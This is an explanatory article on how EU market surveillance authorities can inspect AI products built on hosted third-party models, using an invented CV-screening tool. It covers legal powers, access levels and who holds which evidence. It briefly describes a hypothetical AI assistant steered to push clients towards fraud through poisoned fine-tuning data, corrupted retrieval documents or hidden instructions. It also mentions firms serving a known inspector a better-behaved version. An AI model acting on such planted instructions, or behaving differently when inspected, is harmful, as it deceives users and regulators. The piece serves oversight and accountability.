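# How market surveillance authorities can inspect AI products built on models they cannot access

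## What is market surveillance, and why is a third party's model an obstacle?

Market surveillance is how public authorities check products already on sale. In the European Union, it covers a large share of manufactured goods, including toys, lifts and radio equipment. The EU's AI Act extended it to AI systems in 2024. Each member state appoints one or more market surveillance authorities, which can order a company to correct a product, withdraw it from sale or recall it from users.

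Companies do most of the checking themselves, before sale. They may put non-food goods on the EU market without approval from a market surveillance authority, but they must make sure the goods meet the legal requirements, according to *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) by the EU Product Compliance Network, a body of national officials. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance, leaves ultimate responsibility with the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name.

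Some products also need an assessment by an independent body before sale. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, contrasts these assessments of high-risk AI with the checks that market surveillance authorities make afterwards. Few kinds of AI software need an independent assessment. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act added a list of the categories for which governments can appoint such bodies, and outside regulated products the list includes only biometric uses. For most other high-risk software, the first outsider to examine the product may well be a market surveillance inspector.

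### How an authority checks a product

An authority may plan a campaign on one type of product, based on the likely hazards and the company's record, or it may respond to a complaint, an accident or a tip from customs. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The inspector then obtains samples, usually unannounced, so that the company cannot supply specially prepared ones. Next, the inspector reviews the declaration in which the company states that its product complies, and the technical file that supports it. These documents are enough to settle some cases. In others, the authority or an outside laboratory tests the product against the technical requirements.

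If the product fails, the authority tells the company, hears its explanation and gives it a chance to fix the problem voluntarily. The authority issues orders if the company does too little, and can issue them immediately if the risk is serious. When an authority in one member state decides that a product breaks the rules, authorities in the others presume the same unless their own investigation concludes otherwise.

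The authority must demonstrate that the samples it took are non-compliant, and the company must then show whether the rest of its production has the same fault. This burden of proof matters for AI because an inspector can act on a fault without having examined everything. An authority that finds nothing wrong should still never tell the company that its product complies, according to *Good Practice for Market Surveillance*, because it has not fully assessed the product or how the company makes it.

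The procedure assumes that the sample contains the whole product. An inspector who buys a toaster gets its thermostat too, and can seal a second toaster for an independent retest, knowing that it will not change in storage. In 2019, EU legislators wrote that authorities struggle to test goods sold online "due to the lack of physical access to products", but an inspector can at least order those goods. With much AI software, the inspector can buy a subscription but cannot obtain the model that performs most of the product's functions. The model stays on another company's servers, and its owner can change it overnight.

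### The companies behind one product

In an invented example, a small European firm sells a CV-screening tool to employers. A recruiter uploads a job description and a batch of applications, and the tool returns a score for each candidate with a short explanation. A US company owns and runs the language model that reads the CVs. The firm's software sends text to the model and receives the answer through an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). The firm did not build the model and uses it as a hosted model, which means the firm never holds a copy.

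*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. It also mentions hiring as an area where it may be hard to tell whether an AI system treated someone unfairly, because it is often impossible to find out why the system made its decision.

Under the Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, both companies are "providers". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. To distinguish the two companies, the US company is called the model provider here and the European firm the product provider. The employer, which uses the tool in its own work, is the deployer.

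These labels determine who supervises whom. National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, while only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The small firm is responsible for the whole CV tool, including the behaviour of a model whose internals it has never seen.

The firm controls a good deal around the model, and any of it could cause a complaint. Suppose a woman who spent three years caring for a child suspects the tool marked her down.

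- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the firm sends with every request, may tell the model to favour unbroken employment.
- The firm's software may retrieve documents and add them to the request, such as a scoring guide or the employer's earlier job advertisements, and these may contain the same preference.
- Filters may remove names and photographs before the text reaches the model, yet leave in the dates that reveal the gap.
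- The firm may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of its own, here perhaps old CVs with the ratings that recruiters gave them.
- The user interface may show the recruiter only the ten highest scores, so that a small difference in score becomes a rejection.

Or the preference may come from the model, which could have learned it from its original training data. The applicant can't tell which of these is the source.

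Remedies divide in a similar way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, lists safeguards against a different problem, AI-generated sexual images of real people and of children. Some, such as data cleaning and refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests), normally fall to whoever trains the model. A product provider can add others without changing the model, including careful prompt design, checks on incoming prompts and output filters.

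### Who holds the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list the evidence an investigator might want after an AI system causes harm, from training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers) to prompts, logs and the state of the retrieval store. They observe that one investigator rarely has access to all of it. For the CV tool, the main items would typically be held as follows.

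| Item | Who holds it | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, retrieved documents, filter settings | The European firm | Whether the firm's own instructions or materials caused the low score |
| Logs of requests and answers | The European firm, if it kept them; the US company may have its own | What the tool did with this applicant's CV |
| Hiring records | The employer | Whether the recruiter followed the score |
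| Test results | The European firm for the tool; the US company for the model | What each company knew before the complaint |
| Fine-tuning examples | The European firm, and the US company if it ran the fine-tuning | Whether past ratings taught the model the preference |
| Original training data | The US company | Where a preference in the model came from |
| Weights | The US company | How the model arrives at its answers, so far as current methods can tell |
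| Version history | The European firm for its software; the US company for the model | Whether the model under test is the one that scored the applicant |

Companies rarely store the full text that a model received for a particular answer or the internal calculations it performed on that text, so this evidence usually disappears quickly. Unlike a sealed toaster, a hosted model can also change between tests. Providers sometimes update a model without telling anyone, so an inspector who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different version.

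Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case much like this one. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant from another company, and over several weeks the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, hidden instructions in a text the assistant read, an update to the model, or weak controls on the assistant's access to transactions. The advice firm can compare logs and prompts and rerun the parts it controls. The model provider can test whether the fine-tuning data is the cause. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs and is much less confident in its conclusion.

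The case is a thought experiment, so it doesn't measure how much confidence the regulator loses. It also gives the regulator weaker powers than an EU authority, which can require the seller to hand over documents, data and even source code. Those powers would give the inspector access to most of the top half of the table. Access to the bottom half depends on how the firm obtained its model.

### Open weights, hosted models and models made in-house

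The CV firm could have chosen a model with open weights, which the developer publishes for others to download. The firm would then run the model on its own machines and hold a complete copy. An inspector could ask for that copy, keep it, and run the same test on the same version a year later. The original training data would usually still be missing, as would often much of the developer's own testing, but the inspector could examine the model that scored the applicant.

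With a hosted model, the firm has an account and a contract but not the model's weights, so it cannot give the weights to an inspector. It can show the inspector what it sent to the US company, what came back, and any documentation the company gave it. If the firm fine-tunes the model through the API, it supplies the examples, but the model's owner ordinarily keeps the resulting weights.

A company that builds a product on its own model holds everything in the table except the employer's records, so possession is no longer the problem, but a different authority usually supervises the product. Since the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office has had sole competence over most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions include AI in regulated products and certain systems that police forces, border authorities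 and financial institutions provide, but not recruitment tools. If the US company launched its own CV-screening tool, a national authority with suspicions about the company would have to take them to the AI Office.

The remaining difficult case for a national authority is a product built on a model that another company hosts. The product's provider answers to the authority but does not have the model, while the company hosting the model answers to the Commission for it.

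### Black-box access, white-box access and what lies between

Researchers classify outside access to a model by how much of the model a tester can examine. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the model's internal parts, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). An inspector who subscribes to the CV tool gets black-box access to the tool but only an indirect view of the model, because the firm's prompt and filters sit between the inspector and the model.

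The middle ground, often called grey-box access, has no settled meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the logs, prompts and retrieval stores around the model, with no view of the internals. An inspector who has the CV firm's prompts and logs therefore has grey-box access under the second definition, but black-box access with good background information under the first. The difference matters in practice because the firm can supply its logs but not the model's activations. Inspectors can avoid the confusion by naming the specific items they want.

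*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides access more cleanly. It treats black-, grey- and white-box access as successive levels, each including the one below, and puts source code, training data and the developer's internal test results in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. An inspector could in principle have extensive access of one kind and little of the other.

Charnock and colleagues also consider how much time evaluators get. They report that the outside evaluators Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They argue that more access and more time lower the risk of both missing a dangerous ability and overstating one, because evaluators can rerun tests and understand the context of their results. They also stress lasting access to the same version of a model, because nobody can replicate a finding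 without it.

They write about testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, where the developer usually admits the evaluators voluntarily. Not all of their work applies to market surveillance. They treat a product's guardrails as a nuisance because guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do. An inspector of the CV tool wants the guardrails in place, since the law covers the tool as sold. An inspector also has no release date to meet. On the other hand, a developer that invites evaluators can offer them an early version or special settings, while a market surveillance authority that gains access through the seller gets what any customer gets, plus the seller's files.

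Structured access may offer a middle option between a bare API and a full copy of the model. An outsider runs defined tests on the model's internals under controls, while the weights stay with their owner. For now, this access depends largely on the developer's goodwill. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties often get only black-box access through an API, at the developer's discretion.

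### When the rules start to apply

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of the AI Act. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states as reasons. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. The standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing on the timetable.

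Three dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* matter most for products built on other companies' models:

- 2 August 2026: enforcement began for the rules on general-purpose AI models, which had applied to their providers for a year. National authorities could also start enforcing the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules.
- 2 December 2027: the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, meaning AI in the sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III. These include employment, as the National Law Review noted in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so this is the date for the CV tool.
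- 2 August 2028: the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products apply, for example to a safety component in a surgical robot. Machinery follows a separate track, in which the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by the same date.

In December 2026, the Commission can already enforce the Act against the US company as a model provider, but the high-risk requirements for the European firm's tool are still a year away. Even after that, the tool may be exempt for some time, because a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A firm that replaces the model inside its product in 2028 will have to work out whether that counts as a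 significant change. If the model provider makes the replacement without telling the firm, the firm may not know that it has to assess the change.

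## What can an authority demand from the company that sells the product?

An inspector investigating the CV tool has two sets of powers over the European firm that sells it. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general market surveillance law, applies to every AI system covered by the AI Act, high-risk or not. Article 74 of the AI Act adds powers that mostly concern high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Article 74*, its published version of the amended text, states that any reference to a product in the 2019 law includes AI systems, so a software company cannot avoid that law by arguing that it sells a service. *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, a legal commentary by Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), explains that the clause precludes any dispute over whether AI systems are products. Article 74 of the Act also extends the 2019 law to everyone the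 AI Act regulates, including deployers, so the inspector can send demands to the employer as well.

### Powers from general product law

Every member state must give its authorities at least the powers listed in Article 14(4) (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated text). National law may let an authority use a power directly or through another public body, or may require a court's agreement first.

The authority can require documents, technical specifications, data and other information about how the product works and whether it complies, and can take copies. This applies whatever the format and wherever the information is stored, so the CV firm can't refuse to hand over its system prompt on the grounds that the file is on an American cloud server. The authority can also demand access to "embedded software" when it needs that access to assess compliance. In a washing machine, embedded software is the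 code on the control chip, and every machine contains a copy. The CV firm's nearest equivalent is its own code. An authority could argue that the model is embedded too, since the tool does nothing useful without it, but the firm would still have no copy to hand over.

An authority can also ask about the supply chain, the number of products on the market and other products with the same technical characteristics. If the product uses a hosted model, the inspector can find out which company supplies the model, which version the firm ordered, and whether the firm's other products depend on it. But the firm may not know the whole chain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that cloud companies often resell access to other developers' models. A firm that buys access this way has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the developer.

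Inspectors may arrive unannounced and enter any premises that the company uses for its business. At the CV firm's office they might find the code repository, test records, supplier contracts and the control panel for the API account. Article 74(5) also lets them inspect remotely, which may be the only useful way when the staff work from home and the firm owns no servers. An inspector could ask an engineer to share a screen and open the live system prompt before anyone has time to edit it. The US company's data centre is harder to inspect. The CV firm buys a service that runs there, but the building probably doesn't count as premises that the firm uses, and an EU inspector cannot simply enter a site in the United States.

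If the firm is in another member state, the inspector can ask the authority there to obtain the information. That authority has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. It may refuse if the inspector hasn't shown why the information is necessary, or if complying would substantially impair its own activities.

The authority can also acquire samples under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. For the CV tool, the sample is an account, so an inspector can sign up as a small employer and upload CVs. Article 74(5) allows the inspector to do this from the authority's own office. A cover identity matters more here than when buying a product in a shop, because the firm can see who has logged in and could give a known inspector a version that behaves better.

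Reverse engineering reveals less because the inspector has no copy of the model to take apart and can only draw conclusions about it from its answers. The inspector can also study the code that the tool sends to a browser or phone, and the traffic between that device and the firm's server. The traffic between the firm's server and the US company does not pass through the inspector's computer.

Authorities may open an investigation on their own initiative and use any kind of information as evidence, so they could start one from a rejected applicant's screenshots. They can also order corrections and impose penalties. They must use all these powers proportionately, taking into account the actual or potential harm. Before issuing an order, they must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, and the order must state its exact grounds.

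### Data sets and source code

For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data used to develop the system, as far as their tasks require it. They can get this access through an API or another remote connection, with security safeguards. Remote access suits the CV firm's fine-tuning examples, which may be real people's applications, because the inspector can search them without taking a copy.

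It is less clear whether "training data" includes the text on which the US company originally trained its model. The amended Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines training data as data used to fit an AI system's learnable parameters. On a broad reading, the US company's text qualifies because it shaped the parameters of the model inside the tool. But Article 74(12) covers data used to develop high-risk systems, and the US company was developing a general-purpose model. On either reading, the firm can only give access to data it has, which in practice means its fine-tuning examples and its own test sets.

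Source code is harder to obtain. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can base on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The 2019 law requires only that access to embedded software be necessary. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou describe the AI Act as the special law, with the 2019 law applying where the Act has no rule of its own. If they are right, the Act's stricter test governs high-risk systems, and an inspector may need less justification to see the code of an ordinary chatbot than that of a recruitment tool.

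The firm might also argue that the stricter test covers its system prompt, which programmers often store alongside their code. None of these provisions mentions system prompts. The inspector still has a good argument for seeing the prompt, because the technical documentation must explain the system's general logic and what its designers meant it to optimise for. In a thin product, much of that information is in the prompt.

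### Does source code include the weights?

Article 74 does not specify whether "source code" includes a model's weights. The best reason to read the term broadly is that most of a language model's behaviour depends on its weights, whereas code largely determines what conventional software does. An inspector who read the code that runs a model, without its weights, would learn little about why one applicant scored below another.

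The wording of related texts favours the narrower reading, that "source code" excludes model weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission may examine general-purpose models, lists access to source code and to model weights separately. The Commission's power under the Act covers APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves room for weights, but Article 74(13) mentions only source code. *Recital 104*, in the Act's preamble, calls weights "parameters".

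Commentators also tend to distinguish source code from model weights, though usually in passing. Schnurr lists them separately among the assets that a supplier may want to protect. In *Open source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 infers from the Act that a model consists of its architecture, its parameters (including weights) and the code that runs it. Neither was discussing what an inspector may demand. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no national court had yet referred a question about the 2019 law to the EU's Court of Justice, so there was no ruling to draw on.

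For the CV firm, the answer makes little difference, because it has no weights to hand over. It would matter if the firm had downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its own machines, because only the firm would have the fine-tuned weights. If an inspector were denied access to them under Article 74(13), the inspector could still argue that they are "data" on the technical aspects of the product, which the 2019 law lets authorities demand. The firm would reply that the more specific law takes priority.

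### What the firm must have on file

Much of an inspection depends on documents that the firm must prepare whether or not anyone asks for them. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation for a high-risk system, "as applicable" to the system in question. For the CV tool, the most useful items would be:

- the version of the tool and its relation to earlier versions
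- how the firm used, integrated or modified other companies' pre-trained systems
- the design choices, including the assumptions about the people on whom employers will use the tool
- the testing procedures, the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports
- the accuracy for specific groups of people, along with foreseeable sources of discrimination
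- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

The firm can produce most of this without help from the US company. Schnurr accepts that a provider can in principle test the finished system's performance independently, although the supplier's results would help find the cause of a weakness. For example, the firm could run pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break through its tool and record the scores.

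Annex IV requires data sheets describing the training methods, the data sets and their origin, but only "where relevant". A company that did no training will say the data sheets are not relevant. An inspector may answer that the data's origin is highly relevant to a tool that ranks people, and the annex does not settle the matter.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs under its control. Schnurr observes that when the model comes through an API, the provider typically has no access to the logs generated at the model's end. The CV firm's logs therefore cover only its own side of the exchange. Employers must keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026). If an applicant complains after a year, the employer may already have deleted them.

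### The agreement with the supplier

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies that the paragraph covers, so the US company can no longer argue that a model falls outside the list.

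Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption does not extend to general-purpose AI models. The developer of an open-weight language model therefore formally has the duty, even if it has never heard of the CV firm. Schnurr argues that the duty should arise only where the supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would excuse a developer whose model the firm downloaded without a contract, and a web search service that the tool queries while running, whose owner may not know that a recruitment product depends on it.

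Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless their conduct shows that they knew of the use and accepted it. Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out. Article 25(2) has one, but only for cases where someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. If the CV firm had built its tool by repurposing a general chatbot, the chatbot's provider would have to supply adequate documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

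Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft sells access to other developers' models, so it would benefit from a narrow duty on suppliers. The practical concern behind the proposal is still reasonable. A supplier with thousands of customers cannot write each a separate compliance report, and it may refuse to serve high-risk products if the duty is vague.

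Even where the duty applies, Schnurr reads it as allowing the firm to ask only for what it needs to meet a specific obligation, and the supplier may decline broad or speculative requests. At a minimum, the supplier must provide the relevant information that the firm cannot reasonably obtain itself. This could include the risks the supplier has identified, the scope of its testing, the results of any bias assessments and notice of updates. The Act's preamble says that the duty should not compromise trade secrets, which Schnurr suggests may include model weights. A supplier can therefore comply with the agreement without sharing the weights.

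The agreement also gives the inspector no direct claim on the supplier, because the supplier owes its help to the firm. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could send sensitive material to regulators instead, but finds no stand-alone legal basis for this in Article 25(4). The inspector can at least demand the agreement from the firm, and the correspondence showing what the firm requested and received.

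### Who answers for what the supplier withholds?

Suppose the US company ignores the firm's questions or answers them with a link to its marketing material. The firm then tells the inspector that it is willing to document the model but lacks the information to do so.

The firm is still responsible for the tool. The Act places the high-risk requirements on the provider of the system, and the supplier agreement exists to help that provider meet them. Article 25(4) contains no exception for cases where the supplier fails to help. Under the 2019 law, an authority must require corrective action when a product does not conform, and it need not first show that the seller was careless or knew of the fault. Corrective action may include fixing purely formal failures. An inspector can therefore act if the file lacks accuracy figures for relevant groups, without proving that the model discriminates.

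There is also a practical case for this rule. If a supplier's silence were a defence, firms would have a reason to choose silent suppliers, and the risk would pass to job applicants, who have no say in the choice. Teichmann proposes four tests for deciding who should bear a duty: who controls the matter, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who is capable of acting. For recruitment, the first three point largely to the CV firm. It chose the model, decided to use it to rank applicants and earns money from the result, while the US company may not know that its model is being used on CVs.

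The fourth test often leads to the opposite conclusion. Teichmann acknowledges that a company using a closed model through an API cannot realistically explain how the model works internally. A small firm also has little chance of negotiating a change, because it accepts the same standard terms as everyone else and the US company supplying the model would lose very little if it left. The Act generally assigns duties by role, not size, so a firm of ten people has broadly the same responsibility for its recruitment tool as a multinational would. If the authority finds non-compliance, the firm may also have to pay for the investigation, because member states can let authorities recover all their costs, including testing.

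*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds a reason to doubt that the rule makes products safer. It notes that software companies in the US have shifted risk management onto their users, which can undermine risk management when the responsible party lacks practical control. It also notes that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone builds the model into a particular product. So the CV firm may be unable to repair the model, and the US company may be unable to foresee what the repair should achieve in recruitment.

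This objection is strong when the missing information is about the model itself, such as the make-up of its training data. Annex IV's "where relevant" gives an authority room to accept an honest statement that the firm asked and got no answer. The objection is much weaker for information the firm could have produced itself. Testing a recruitment tool on CVs with career breaks takes some money and skill, but it does not require the model's weights or the US company's permission. A firm that cannot afford to test whether its product treats applicants fairly has a poor case for selling it to employers.

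The firm can also change supplier, although this may make its product worse or more expensive. If it chose an open-weight model, it would at least have a fixed copy to test. But if many suppliers' terms ruled out use in recruitment, small firms would have fewer models to choose from, and companies that build their own models would gain an advantage.

### What the inspector of the CV tool gets

Once the high-risk requirements apply to the tool, the inspector's demands to the firm would produce roughly the following.

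| The inspector demands | The firm can provide | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A description of the tool and its use of the model, the risk assessment, and test reports with results by group | The US company's account of how it trained and tested the model, unless the firm obtained it |
| Prompts, retrieved documents and filter settings | Current copies, and earlier ones if the firm kept them | Any instructions or filters that the US company adds on its own servers |
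| Data sets | Fine-tuning examples and test CVs | The model's original training data |
| Logs | Requests sent and answers received, as far as the firm recorded them | Logs from inside the US company's service |
| Source code, if both conditions are met | The firm's own software | The model's code and weights |
| Supplier agreement and correspondence | What the firm asked for and what it was told | Whatever the US company chose not to disclose |
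| An account, opened under a cover identity | Scores for CVs that the inspector submits | The process inside the model that produced the scores |

The middle column may be enough in the case of the applicant with the career break. If the system prompt, a scoring guide or the fine-tuning examples favour unbroken employment, the inspector has found a likely cause in material that the firm holds and can change.

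The case is harder if the inspector finds no fault in any of these and the tool still gives lower scores to CVs with career breaks. The preference then probably comes from the model, and the firm has no document that explains it. The inspector can still ask for the firm's own test results on career breaks. If the firm never ran such a test, the inspector can ask why its risk assessment left out a foreseeable problem for a recruitment tool, and the firm cannot blame the US company for that.

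## What can an authority obtain from the company that made the model?

An inspector may find nothing in the CV firm's prompts, scoring guides and fine-tuning examples that would penalise a career break, even though the tool marks down applicants who have had one. The US company that made the model may be able to explain why, because it knows what data it trained the model on, which tests it ran and what it changed between versions. But the US company doesn't sell the tool, and the Commission enforces the rules on the company's model, so a national inspector has to make most requests through the AI Office.

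The AI Act offers two formal routes. Under Article 75(3), the inspector can ask the AI Office for information about the model. The AI Office must answer within 30 days, but only if the product is high-risk. Under Article 88(2), the inspector can ask the Commission to use its own powers against the model provider, which go as far as examining the weights. This route also covers products that aren't high-risk, but the Commission has no deadline and doesn't have to agree.

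### A request for information under Article 75(3)

The European Commission's *Article 75* sets out a procedure in four steps, which the July 2026 amendment left unchanged:

1. An authority investigating a high-risk AI system can't finish because it lacks certain information about the general-purpose model inside.
2. The authority has already made "all appropriate efforts" to get that information.
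3. The authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
4. The AI Office supplies the information it considers relevant to whether the system complies, without delay and within 30 days at the latest.

The requirement that the investigation has stalled may rule out a request even when the information would be useful. An inspector who runs pairs of CVs through the tool and finds a large, consistent penalty for career breaks may have enough evidence to act against the firm, whatever the cause. The inspector can then conclude the investigation, and so arguably has no right to use Article 75(3) to find out where the penalty comes from. The procedure suits cases where testing is inconclusive. For example, the penalty might be small and erratic, and the inspector might want to know whether the US company saw the same pattern in its own tests. Or the firm's technical file might rely on accuracy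 figures from the US company that the firm cannot check.

The Act doesn't define "all appropriate efforts". A careful inspector would demand everything the firm holds, including its written agreement with the US company, keep a record of that demand, and check whether the firm has used its rights under the agreement.

The inspector would also have the firm send the unanswered questions to the US company. Many model providers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories commit to answer a product provider's necessary questions within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances and subject to trade secrets, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), an unofficial copy of the relevant chapter. So this step need not take long. The inspector could also write to the US company directly. Since "appropriate"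 efforts presumably don't have to include every conceivable one, an authority that has done all this has a good case for going to the AI Office.

The AI Office decides what is relevant, so the inspector may receive extracts or a summary and can't tell what the Office left out. There are reasons for such a filter, since model documentation contains trade secrets and the AI Office should know more about these models than most national inspectorates. But the Office hasn't investigated the CV tool and may not realise that, for example, a collection of recruiters' ratings in the training data matters to the case. The inspector will probably learn more by asking whether the US company tested the model on CVs with gaps in employment, and what it found, than by asking for "the documentation".

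Article 75(3) also applies the procedure that national authorities use to help each other across borders. Under that procedure, an authority can refuse a request that would substantially impair its own work. It is unclear whether the AI Office could refuse on this ground, but the requirement that it "shall supply" the information suggests that it could not.

The 30 days may also be tight. If the AI Office doesn't already have the information, it must get it from the US company, read it and decide what to pass on within those 30 days. That is realistic if the company has the document on file, but less so if its engineers have to search old test results.

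Authorities must keep what they receive confidential, which could make it awkward to use. If the inspector orders the CV firm to correct its tool, the order must state its grounds, and these may involve the US company's trade secrets. The order could then reveal those secrets to the firm, which is the company's customer and may one day compete with it.

Through this procedure, the AI Office can pass on information, including the results of tests that the US company has run. Article 75(3) doesn't entitle an inspector to a new test, such as running a thousand pairs of CVs through the model without the firm's prompt. The procedure is also limited to products in the high-risk categories, so an authority investigating an ordinary customer service chatbot can't use it.

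### What the model provider must have on file

The quickest answers will come from documents that the US company had to prepare anyway. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up:

- technical documentation of the model, covering how the company trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, for the AI Office and national authorities on request
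- information for companies that build on the model, which must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations
- a public summary of the content used for training.

The inspector can get the information that the model provider gives its customers from the CV firm, and the summary is public. The technical documentation is harder to get but should be more complete, because Article 53 lets a model provider protect its trade secrets when it informs customers but makes no such exception for authorities. Authorities must instead keep what they receive confidential.

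The code of practice turns these duties into a template, the Model Documentation Form. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Transparency Chapter*, the form marks each item as meant for product providers, the AI Office or national authorities. A signatory releases the items meant for authorities only when the AI Office asks, even if a national authority wants them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the task. The chapter specifically mentions checks on high-risk products whose provider is not the model provider, as with the CV tool.

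The code is narrower than the Act here. Article 53 names national authorities as recipients of the technical documentation and doesn't require them to go through the AI Office. A voluntary code can't remove a legal duty, and the copy that AGORA published states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But in practice, a signatory that receives a letter from a national authority will probably refer it to the AI Office. Only the Commission can enforce Article 53, and it has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

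An inspector should also name the model version and the date in the request. Signatories keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after they place the model on the market, but they commit to supply information "in its most up-to-date form". If the tool scored the applicant in March and the US company updated the model in May, the current documentation may describe different behaviour.

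Even complete documentation may not answer the question. It describes a model that people use for tasks from translation to programming, and the US company may never have tested it on career breaks. If the company replies that no such test exists, the authority still learns that the CV firm could not have relied on its supplier's testing and should have run its own. Signatories also commit to supply information beyond the form if a national authority needs it for its supervision and the AI Office asks for it.

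Developers of open-source models need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for customers if the weights are public and the licence allows free use, modification and distribution. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. So if the CV firm had built its tool on a small open-source model, the inspector could examine the weights but might find no document that explains how the developer produced them. The developer would still have to publish the training summary and cooperate with authorities.

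### Asking the Commission to use its own powers

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for model providers. Its second paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, considers this even more important than Article 75(3). Besides passing on information, the Commission could respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model or requiring the provider to take measures.

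The Commission would probably start with a request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the model provider complies with the Act. It can set a deadline and fine the provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It cannot demand additional information solely to find out whether the CV tool treats applicants fairly, because that question concerns another company's compliance.

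The Commission would have to connect the national authority's inquiry to the US company's own obligations. For example, it could ask whether the company told the CV firm enough about the model's limitations for the firm to meet its obligations, as Article 53 requires. This is easier if the company has signed the code of practice, because signatories have agreed to answer requests that serve a national authority's supervision. A company that hasn't signed could argue that the Commission is using its powers for a purpose that Article 91 doesn't mention.

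If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the European AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows evaluations to check the model provider's compliance or to investigate systemic risks at EU level from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 spells out how deep an evaluation can go. The Commission's decision can require access to:

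- the model's API, with a minimum speed and capacity if the evaluation needs them
- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the state of the system during an interaction, which evaluators may inspect and modify
- anything that the company's own employees can access.

The company may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make it switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A cover identity serves much the same purpose for an inspector testing the CV tool.

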